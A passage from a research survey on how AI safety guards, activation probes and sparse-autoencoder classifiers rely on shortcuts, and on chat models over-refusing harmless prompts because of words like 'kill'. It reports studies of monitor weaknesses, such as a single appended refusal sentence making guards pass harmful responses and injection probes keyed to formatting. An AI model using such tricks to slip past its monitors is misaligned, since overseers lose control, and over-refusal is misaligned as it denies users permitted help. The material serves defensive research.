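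To test whether the tags themselves mattered, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 steps containing them, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps from each of four domains. One edit renamed the tags UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT and kept the text inside. Another replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes but kept their descriptions. The last two columns below show the effect on all 64 steps, in percentage points for the first three guards.

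| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, tags present | Harmless steps blocked, tags absent | Renaming the tags | Renaming the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.4% | −8.3 | +11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.2% | 0.7% | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (one call per version) | 5.3% | 1.1% | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| TS-Guard (compressed copy for the edits) | 9.7% | 6.0% | 3 of 64 verdicts changed | 3 of 63 verdicts changed |

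Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so its decisions changed only on harmless steps. Its accuracy was 73% on the originals, 82% with the new tags and 62% with the coded tool names. The placebo edit lowered the blocking rate by only 1.6 points. These estimates are rough because the effect of the new tags came from just 6 of the 64 steps.

For Luna, a small OpenAI model, the tags predicted the label and were associated with the guard's verdicts, but renaming them had no measurable effect. For Haiku, renaming the tags reduced blocking of harmless steps by only 17 points, compared with a 74-point gap in the original comparison. Most of that gap must come from something other than the tags' exact wording, such as the planted text inside them.

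It's also unclear whether Haiku's sensitivity is a mistake. The new tags mark the text as untrusted more explicitly, and a tool with a meaningless name may deserve more suspicion. No independent reviewers checked that the edits left the correct decision unchanged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore claim only that the guard is sensitive to these edits, and they did not try to repair the guard.

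### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose their cues after inspecting the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search as well as the causal test, although they tested ordinary text classifiers and not guard models. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
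2. The pipeline removes duplicates and runs the code on the training data. It keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. For each remaining pattern, it checks texts where the pattern points to the wrong label. If the classifier chooses that label unusually often, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a second model checks the rewrites. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.
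4. The same lines of code sort the training texts into balanced groups for retraining.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, after training them to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The search selected ten patterns, including words shared between the sentences and negation in the second sentence. Earlier researchers had found both of these by hand. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

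Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set designed so that guessing from shared words fails, and lowered its score on the original task by at most 1.2 points.

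The causal test also rejected every candidate examined in film-review classifiers. Words such as "wonderful" predicted the label well, but removing them while keeping the review positive barely changed the prediction, presumably because the rest of the review was still positive. The pipeline was not set up to look for identity words, but six of the ten patterns it found on Civil Comments contained them. Retraining the final layer of BERT on balanced groups raised accuracy from 59% to 72% on the combination of identity and label where it had been lowest. An earlier method that needed hand-labeled groups reached about the same accuracy.

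The approach has two main limits. It can't find a shortcut, such as a general writing style, that nobody can express as a simple rule about the text. The rewrites also often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect of one pattern may include the effects of others.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the best of several responses. In its Safety subset, apologetic refusal language predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161. Length and formatting predicted rejected responses in the Focus subset, and markdown headers were predictive in the Factuality subset. Only the precise instruction-following subset had no significant patterns among 95 candidates.

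These are flaws in the data, because a reward model that favored apologies could do well on much of the Safety subset without judging harm. They don't show that any reward model does this. The researchers didn't run a target model on RewardBench 2, so this audit stopped at the first of the three levels.

### Keywords and refusals in chat guards

For guard models that read chats, other researchers have completed the causal step. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that separated safe from harmful prompts in the training data of two open guards, WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard. They scored each word w for each label y with

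LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)),

which is high for words that are both common and strongly associated with the label. In WildGuard's data, the top five items for the safe label were "?", "I," "What," "How" and "can." Safe prompts there tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands such as "Write" or "Create."

Tasawong and colleagues then made meaningless prompts out of words associated with harm, and both guards rejected more of them as the number of words grew. When they added words associated with safety to 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard accepted 135 of them and WildGuard 20, up from roughly 40 and 5, as estimated from the guards' reported detection rates.

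In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) object that a string of unrelated words is a strange input and could change what a prompt means. They use a cleaner test, adding a single refusal sentence to a harmful response and leaving the harmful content in place. A guard should still flag the response.

The training data gave the researchers reason to suspect that guards treat refusal as a sign of harmlessness. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled harmless. Developers often collect safe responses from models trained to refuse and harmful responses from models without that training, so responses that both refuse and cause harm are rare. The correlation resembles the one in RewardBench 2, but here the researchers tested whether guards rely on it.

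Many guard models rely on shortcuts. Adding a refusal sentence to a harmful response could change WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. At least one of three refusal sentences did so for 38% of harmful responses, compared with under 1% for three unrelated sentences. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were also affected, but less so, and smaller versions of a guard were usually more vulnerable. Two guards trained on Aegis2 data, to which the developers had added 5,200 more varied safe responses, reacted little more to refusals than to unrelated sentences. They may still be vulnerable to other shortcuts. NemoGuard, which also comes from the Aegis2 project, was the more vulnerable of the two guards in the keyword test.

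The guards often correctly labeled a response as complying with the request but still called it harmless. Feng and colleagues could check this because WildGuard and some other guards report separately whether a response refuses. Depending on the guard, the refusal label changed in only 19% to 66% of the mistaken harm verdicts, so misreading the whole response as a refusal does not explain all the mistakes.

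### Sensitivity to paraphrase

A guard can also change its verdict when a response is reworded without changing its meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase responses and scored the results with two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. When a guard had confidently rated the original safe, a paraphrase reversed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. When it had confidently rated the original unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases.

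The second range probably overstates the problem. The model that checked whether the paraphrases were equivalent was small and not very reliable, and some of the rewrites in the paper clearly change the meaning. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access." Llama Guard rated the second much safer, which is reasonable because the two sentences mean different things. Unlike the refusal test, the paraphrase test also can't identify the feature that caused a change.

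### Which guards the researchers repaired

Three of these teams went on to repair guards: Tasawong and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Pinneri and Louizos. Ravuru and Srivastava repaired only BERT and RoBERTa classifiers.

Tasawong and colleagues corrected WildGuard's raw scores without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which preserves the keywords but destroys most of the meaning, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score:

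corrected f(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here λ depends on the share of associated keywords in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, from 69% to 75%. But recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flagged, fell from 94% to 86%. Correcting for safe-associated words lowered precision and raised recall. The keywords had helped the guard classify many prompts correctly, and the correction did not replace them with a better signal.

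In the most successful repair, Feng and colleagues tried to remove the refusal shortcut from inside seven guards. They froze each guard's weights and trained an on-off switch for every attention head and feed-forward neuron. The training aimed to divide these components into two sets, one that would reproduce the guard's normal verdicts and another that would reproduce its mistaken ones. They then permanently turned off the second set, which contained 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

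For responses that began with the refusal sentence, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The researchers had chosen the components using only such responses, but failures also fell when the refusal came in the middle or at the end, and on two other datasets. Performance on unedited responses changed little on average, and the guards could still recognize genuine refusals. This suggests that the shortcut is at least partly separate from the ability to recognize refusals.

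The main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they don't show how well the repair works for refusals worded differently. Some guards also became more likely to flag responses in general. After the repair, the smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of harmful responses, up from 64%, but its precision, calculated from the reported F1 scores, fell from about 70% to 56%. Some of its apparent resistance to refusal sentences may come from a lower threshold for calling something harmful.

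Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned their six guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target made the guards more consistent, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. They therefore used a target that depended on how the scores were spread. For example, if a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile. With this method, Llama Guard 3's average rate of reversed verdicts fell from 45% to 25%, and its accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose from 72% to 75%.

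The repair had mixed results on styles that the training had not included, such as legalese and pirate talk. After the repair, all six guards reversed fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts, but three reversed more of their confident "safe" verdicts. For the larger Granite Guardian, the reversal rate for confident "safe" verdicts rose from 19% to 27%.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a different kind of guard, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the whole text fits a model of safe data and a model of unsafe data. Several conventional guards did much worse when the decisive evidence came early in a long text, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best performance. The user's prompt also influenced how WildGuard and several other guards judged a response. In a test of this effect, about 30% of their decisions changed, compared with 6% for LLaDA-Guard.

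### Guards that explain their verdicts

Auditors could find shortcuts more easily if a guard's explanations reliably matched the reasons for its verdicts. Two recent guards reason internally with vectors instead of words, which is faster, and produce a readable explanation only on request.

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small language model to explain a guard's verdict using the conversation and the guard's internal reasoning vectors. Another language model judged 88% of the explanations for the largest guard acceptable, and human reviewers of a sample agreed with 95% of such judgments. But a version that saw only the conversation still produced acceptable explanations 84% of the time, so an acceptable explanation is weak evidence of how the guard reached its verdict. Liu and colleagues state that their results do not establish causal faithfulness, and they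 include an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a guard model that lists the words or phrases that make a prompt unsafe. LR-Guard can also reconstruct an argument that the prompt is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two.

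Islam and colleagues tested whether the reasoning vectors affect the guard's verdict by replacing a prompt's vectors with those from another prompt of similar length. Vectors from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the correct answer, so the vectors do influence the verdict. The researchers did not test the readable explanations this way. They compared the listed phrases with existing annotations, and the reconstructed arguments with those of the larger-output "teacher" model that LR-Guard had learned from.

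A guard trained to list the phrases that annotators chose may list a dangerous-sounding noun even if its verdict depended on the prompt being a command. An auditor can still use the list to pick phrases for paired edits. To test whether the list reflects what the verdict depended on, the auditor could replace each listed phrase and see whether the verdict changes more than it does after replacing other phrases in the same prompt.

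## Harm detectors built from probes and sparse features

A probe needs much less compute than a guard model because it reads activations that the chat model has already computed, while a guard model has to process the whole conversation with its own network. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a probe adds about 4 milliseconds. Researchers have turned probes from a diagnostic technique into active safety monitors, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, uses them to catch instructions that attackers plant in the material its agents read.

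A probe used to block content can pick up proxy features just as a guard model can, because it learns whatever separates its training examples.

### What malicious-prompt probes react to

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the usual way of building these detectors. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, saved the last layer's activation at the last token, and fitted a simple classifier, or probe, to it. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but caught only between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. Activations from the first or middle layer gave similar results.

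A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. The high scores on those datasets therefore did not require a language model.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes were using by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb," for example, became "How to make a bread." A probe that tracked harm would classify the new prompts as benign, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. GPT-4o then changed the sentence structure of these harmless prompts. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the share of harmless AdvBench rewrites flagged from 79% to 4%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process."

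These tests show that the probes relied on phrasing, but they don't identify exactly which phrasing, because rewording a prompt changes many things at once. The replacement step also produced some odd text because its instructions called for harmless words that sound or look like the originals. A bigger limitation is that the training data had no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so training didn't penalize a probe for relying on phrasing. The results may therefore reflect this training recipe more than probes in general.

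When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the chat models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on every dataset tested. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) try to make more of the information behind such answers available to a probe. They add a short instruction after the user's message that tells the model to classify the input, and they read the activation at the end of the instruction. The system discards the instruction before generating the model's reply, so the reply is unaffected.

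David and Fomin tested each probe on datasets left out of its training, using AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Asking the model to classify each prompt as "malicious" or "benign" raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where AUC was already high. The meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well, so the benefit came mostly from the request to classify. David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probe measures harmfulness.

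### SAE features against raw activations

A classifier can also use SAE features as its input instead of raw activations. Researchers had reason to expect this to help, because a person can read which features the classifier uses, and a classifier limited to a few meaningful features might be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

In October 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team trained classifiers on SAE features and on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons (Bricken, Marcus et al., *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). The team asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included synthetic and human data. When the classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, SAE features did about as well as raw activations on synthetic data, or slightly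 better. Raw activations did slightly better on the human data. SAE features had their largest advantage on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where their AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a less encouraging result. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent. To make the task difficult, they included harmful requests with jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) and harmless prompts that contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something like count the words in that request. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

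An ordinary linear probe was close to perfect even on this test, while the best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalized less well than the linear probe, contrary to the team's prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The linear probe succeeded, unlike the probes that Wang and colleagues tested. The training data is a more likely explanation than the choice of layer, since Wang and colleagues' middle-layer probes also failed. The DeepMind team trained on disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, and had removed some accidental differences from the data.

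In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, using 113 classification datasets. They also tested conditions that might favor SAEs: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. To imitate how a developer would choose a method, they usually selected the one that did best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. Adding SAE classifiers to the available methods brought no consistent improvement under any of these conditions.

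The results from Kantamneni and colleagues may also explain the small advantage that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found for SAE classifiers. When SAE classifiers could use each feature's highest activation across a prompt but ordinary probes saw only the last token, the SAE classifiers won on 19.6% of datasets. Adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to reduced that figure to 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues also gave their raw-activation classifiers the whole prompt, but only by taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

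### Faults that the features exposed in the data

SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the training data. Bricken and colleagues examined the most heavily weighted features in their classifier and found that one feature that strongly predicted harmlessness was active on instructions about academic formatting. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

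Adding text in this style to 300 harmful prompts confirmed that the classifier relied on the formatting. Both the SAE classifier and the one that used raw activations then labeled almost all of the edited prompts harmless. Reading the SAE features had therefore also exposed a weakness in the raw-activation classifier, which did not use those features.

To try to fix the problem, the researchers set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Its performance fell on the synthetic datasets that shared the correlation and stayed about the same on the human data. Someone who looked only at the synthetic test scores would have missed the problem and concluded that removing the feature was a mistake.

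Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in an early version of their data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They made the formatting more consistent before their main comparison. This change also helped the linear probe that beat the SAEs.

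Kantamneni and colleagues found two more such faults and checked whether simpler methods would find them too:

- **Final punctuation.** In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a feature that responded mainly to periods separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. An ordinary logistic regression probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, was also most active on punctuation.
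- **Wrong labels.** In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature was active on sentences that were labeled grammatical but looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression pointed to many of the same sentences.

The simpler method could find both faults, but the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried it. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, without reading the data by hand.

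Finding a shortcut in the data also doesn't show that it causes a classifier's failures on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features in three SAE classifiers by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised out-of-distribution AUC in two of the three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the loss from moving to new data. David and Fomin describe a similar result from an earlier study by Fomin, in which classifiers for malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC on datasets left out of training. The dataset shortcuts that SAE features revealed did not explain the loss.

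### SHIFT: removing a known confound

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a comment on the DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE might not make a sparse classifier generalize better. Marks thought a fairer test would be to let a person decide which features a classifier may use, as in SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method Marks had helped develop.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated SHIFT on a classifier with a deliberately planted confound. The classifier, a linear layer on top of the small language model Pythia-70M, was trained to tell professors from nurses using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Rebalancing the data, the usual remedy, was impossible because there were no female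 professors or male nurses to upweight. SHIFT modified the classifier in four steps.

1. **Find the influential features.** For each SAE feature, estimate how much the classifier's error would change if the feature were zero:

   effect of a = m(x with a = 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log(probability of the correct label)

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the method estimates the effect of removing a feature as −a · ∂m/∂a, where a is the feature's activation, m is the error, and the derivative is averaged between the feature's actual value and zero. For example, if a feature's activation is 2 and the average derivative is −0.3, removing it would raise the error by about 0.6. This step selected 67 features. A person then looks at the texts on which each feature is most active, and at the words whose probability changes most when the feature is set to zero. The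 researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language. The method then ablates the irrelevant features inside the language model. If this hurts performance, the classifier can be retrained on the same biased data with those features still ablated.

The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table below, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means no relationship. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

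| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT, steps 1–3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender without using any labeled examples that separated gender from profession. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later automated the method and turned it into a score for comparing SAEs. The score measures how much of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data ablation closes. In the original experiment, ablation alone raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, compared with 93.0% for the classifier trained on balanced data, closing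 about 86% of the gap.

However, the experiment may have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies works about as well. A probe trained on the remaining text, at an early layer of the same model, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. Ablating only the 10 features that SHIFT had removed from the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each word, gave 85.6% accuracy. Most of the information SHIFT removed was therefore available from individual words.

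Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But in Marks's view, the important result was that a person could remove a known confound without labeled data that isolates it, and word deletion doesn't rule out SAEs doing this for concepts not tied to particular words. Researchers still use the biographies as a test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to compare SHIFT with a faster way of finding influential features, in three language models.

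Harm detection is harder because a feature can be partly relevant. An earlier project, *FIND* (2020), had people turn off features in small text classifiers after looking at word clouds of what activated them. This reduced gender bias on biographies but increased it on two datasets of abusive comments. Many of the features in those two datasets detected phrases that were both abusive and related to gender, so neither keeping nor removing them was clearly right. Under a stricter rule, one annotator turned off every feature involving gender words. This reduced most of the bias measures, but it removed 18 of the 30 features on average, including some that detected abuse. Researchers have since tried similar edits on reward models, with SAE features and with single directions.

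### What an inactive feature proves

SHIFT and SAE-based detectors both depend on features activating when their concept is present, but some interpretable features often fail to activate on relevant text. Tian and colleagues found this by having a language model write new passages similar to text known to activate each feature. They call the share of these new passages that activate the feature its sensitivity.

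A low score could mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To check, the researchers asked people to rate passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed in with real examples and unrelated text, without telling them which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of real examples. So the features usually missed text they should have detected.

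Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. A developer is more likely to find a feature for a narrow kind of harm in a large dictionary, but that feature is also more likely to stay inactive on relevant text. The sensitivity averages cover only fairly common features that still activate on short excerpts, a requirement that excluded up to 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature SAEs.

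Kantamneni and colleagues describe a feature that identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. A harm detector built on a feature like this would work in English but fail in French. Low sensitivity also limits SHIFT, because ablating a "female" feature has no effect on texts where the feature is already inactive, even if the classifier can still infer gender from them in another way.

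### Training on matched examples

A developer can also address the problem through the training data, as Kale and Vishwanath did for probes that detect prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and other material. With the standard training data, a probe learns to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an attack from other moments in the same conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's length and the current position in it reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

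Kale and Vishwanath therefore tested probes on harmless cases that closely match the attacks. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task without the attack, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added such cases to the training data as negative examples and attacks without the special formatting as positive examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged across six open models.

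| Case | Standard probe, familiar apps | Matched training, familiar apps | Standard probe, new apps | Matched training, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the new data, and the rest came from a different way of fitting the probe. With the new fitting method and the old data, the probes still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. The third row is the strongest evidence that the repair generalizes, because it covers harmless instructions addressed to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and no probe had trained on these.

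In new applications, the repaired probes missed many more plain-text attacks at the default threshold. They still ranked these attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probes did (AUC 0.85 versus 0.78), so a lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks. Detection in new applications also varied a lot between models. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

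Choosing a threshold is difficult even when a probe ranks prompts well. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found a stable direction for harmful intent in 12 models, and it also worked on three held-out benchmarks. But according to the paper, a high AUC can hide weak detection. One deployed classifier with an AUC of 0.94 caught only 30% of harmful prompts with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

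*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a related problem using 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. A probe can score the harmful request in each pair higher and still have no good threshold for the whole set. Suppose a probe scores the harmful and harmless requests about explosives 0.9 and 0.7, and those about fraud 0.6 and 0.4. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless explosives request.

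## Refusals triggered by wording rather than harm

A chat model that declines to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" is probably reacting to the word "kill," since stopping a program harms nobody. Some of the probes in the previous section made the same error, but when a chat model makes it, the user also gets no answer.

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Röttger and colleagues wrote an early test set, XSTest, by hand in 2023 and included similarly worded unsafe prompts for contrast. In 2024, Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, which contains 80,000 machine-generated prompts. Its hard subset has 1,319 harmless prompts that even strong models tend to refuse. OR-Bench also includes a separate set of 655 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

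Over-refusal is still common on the hard subset. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, but no closed commercial models. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the hard harmless prompts and 98.6% of the toxic ones. The 88.6% rate is a poor guide to everyday use because the subset contains only difficult cases. The same model refused just 0.3% of the time on 40 ordinary prompts with no harm-related words. Models also differ a lot: on about 250 hard prompts that most of the eight refuse, the refusal rate was 13% for Llama-3.2-3B and 94% for Qwen3.5-9B.

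### What a single word can change

To measure how much individual words matter, Zhang and colleagues first looked for an internal direction that harm words have in common. They added a harm word such as "bomb" to the end of a prompt, and then a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden." For prompt p and word pair w, they calculated

D(p, w) = h(p with harm word) − h(p with neutral word),

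where h is the activation just before the model starts its reply. Averaging D over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs gave the direction. They then ranked 71,583 words by how far each one moved the activation along it. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes came out on top, and "bomb" was at the 97th percentile.

The ranking predicted behavior on new prompts. In all eight models, adding a word from the top of the list raised refusals by 32 to 71 percentage points more than adding one from the bottom. But the ranking depended on the prompts used to build it. A version built on plainly harmless prompts ranked "phytoplankton" high, although adding that word didn't change refusals.

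Adding a word can also change what the prompt asks for. When the researchers added ten highly ranked words to harmless prompts, refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words, but in nearly all of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. Refusing an essay request that ends in "pornographic", for example, is not necessarily a mistake.

Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked word in each hard harmless prompt, which lowered refusals by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word lowered them by 1 to 5 points. However, two independent language models judged that only 33% and 53% of the edits to the highest-ranked words left the request unchanged. On edits that both accepted, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points, so the tested models rely on individual words to some extent.

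They don't rely only on those words. After the replacement, Qwen3.5-4B still refused about 65% of the prompts, down from 93%. The internal direction also depended on context, since it separated XSTest's safe prompts from the unsafe ones almost perfectly even though "kill" was the top word in both groups.

The same kind of edit lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points counting only edits that both judges agreed kept the meaning. The selected word in these prompts usually named the harm, and for a quarter of the prompts the researchers found no harmless-sounding synonym that kept the meaning. Harm words are therefore useful evidence for a refusal, but giving them too much weight is an error when the rest of the request is harmless.

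### How safety training creates triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training links refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests as well as to words associated with harm. For example, a training example might pair a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Training on it strengthens the link between refusal and fraud, but also between refusal and phrases like "Can you help me" or "create a video."

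To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training prompts and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to access the cabinet "legally and securely." They then rewrote these harmless prompts to be less and less like the originals.

A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 4% of the harmless prompts before safety training and 71% after training on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The trained model refused 64% of prompts with one detail dropped and 45% of the loosest rewrites. Llama 2, an older model trained with a different method, showed the same pattern, with refusals falling from 67% to 32%.

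These results support the explanation, but the rewrites changed several things at once. The loosest rewrites were also shorter and vaguer, so they don't show which harmless details the model had linked to refusal.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model may refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or for another reason. Arditi and colleagues (2024) tied refusal to a single internal direction, and researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harm separately from the refusal direction.

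Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Harmless requests that the model refused looked more like other harmless requests at the first position, but more like refused harmful requests at the second. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm direction from the first position and the refusal direction.

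This suggests that at least some over-refusals don't come from mistaking the request for a harmful one. It's also some evidence that the harm direction doesn't just track alarming words. If it did, the wrongly refused requests should have looked harmful at the first position too.

Strengthening either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No." For a harmless request such as making a cake, strengthening the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly," while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No."

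The researchers concluded that the refusal direction does not change the model's assessment of harm. But models also use "No" to refuse, and the researchers' slides show that strengthening the refusal direction made the model answer "No" even when the request was to make a bomb. The direction may therefore push the model towards "No" regardless of its assessment. The test is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence about what the model represents while it refuses.

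In the discussion of the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the refusal direction might not control refusal in the full sense. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may act shallowly, by directly producing refusal words.

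### Shared and specific refusal features

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost unrelated.

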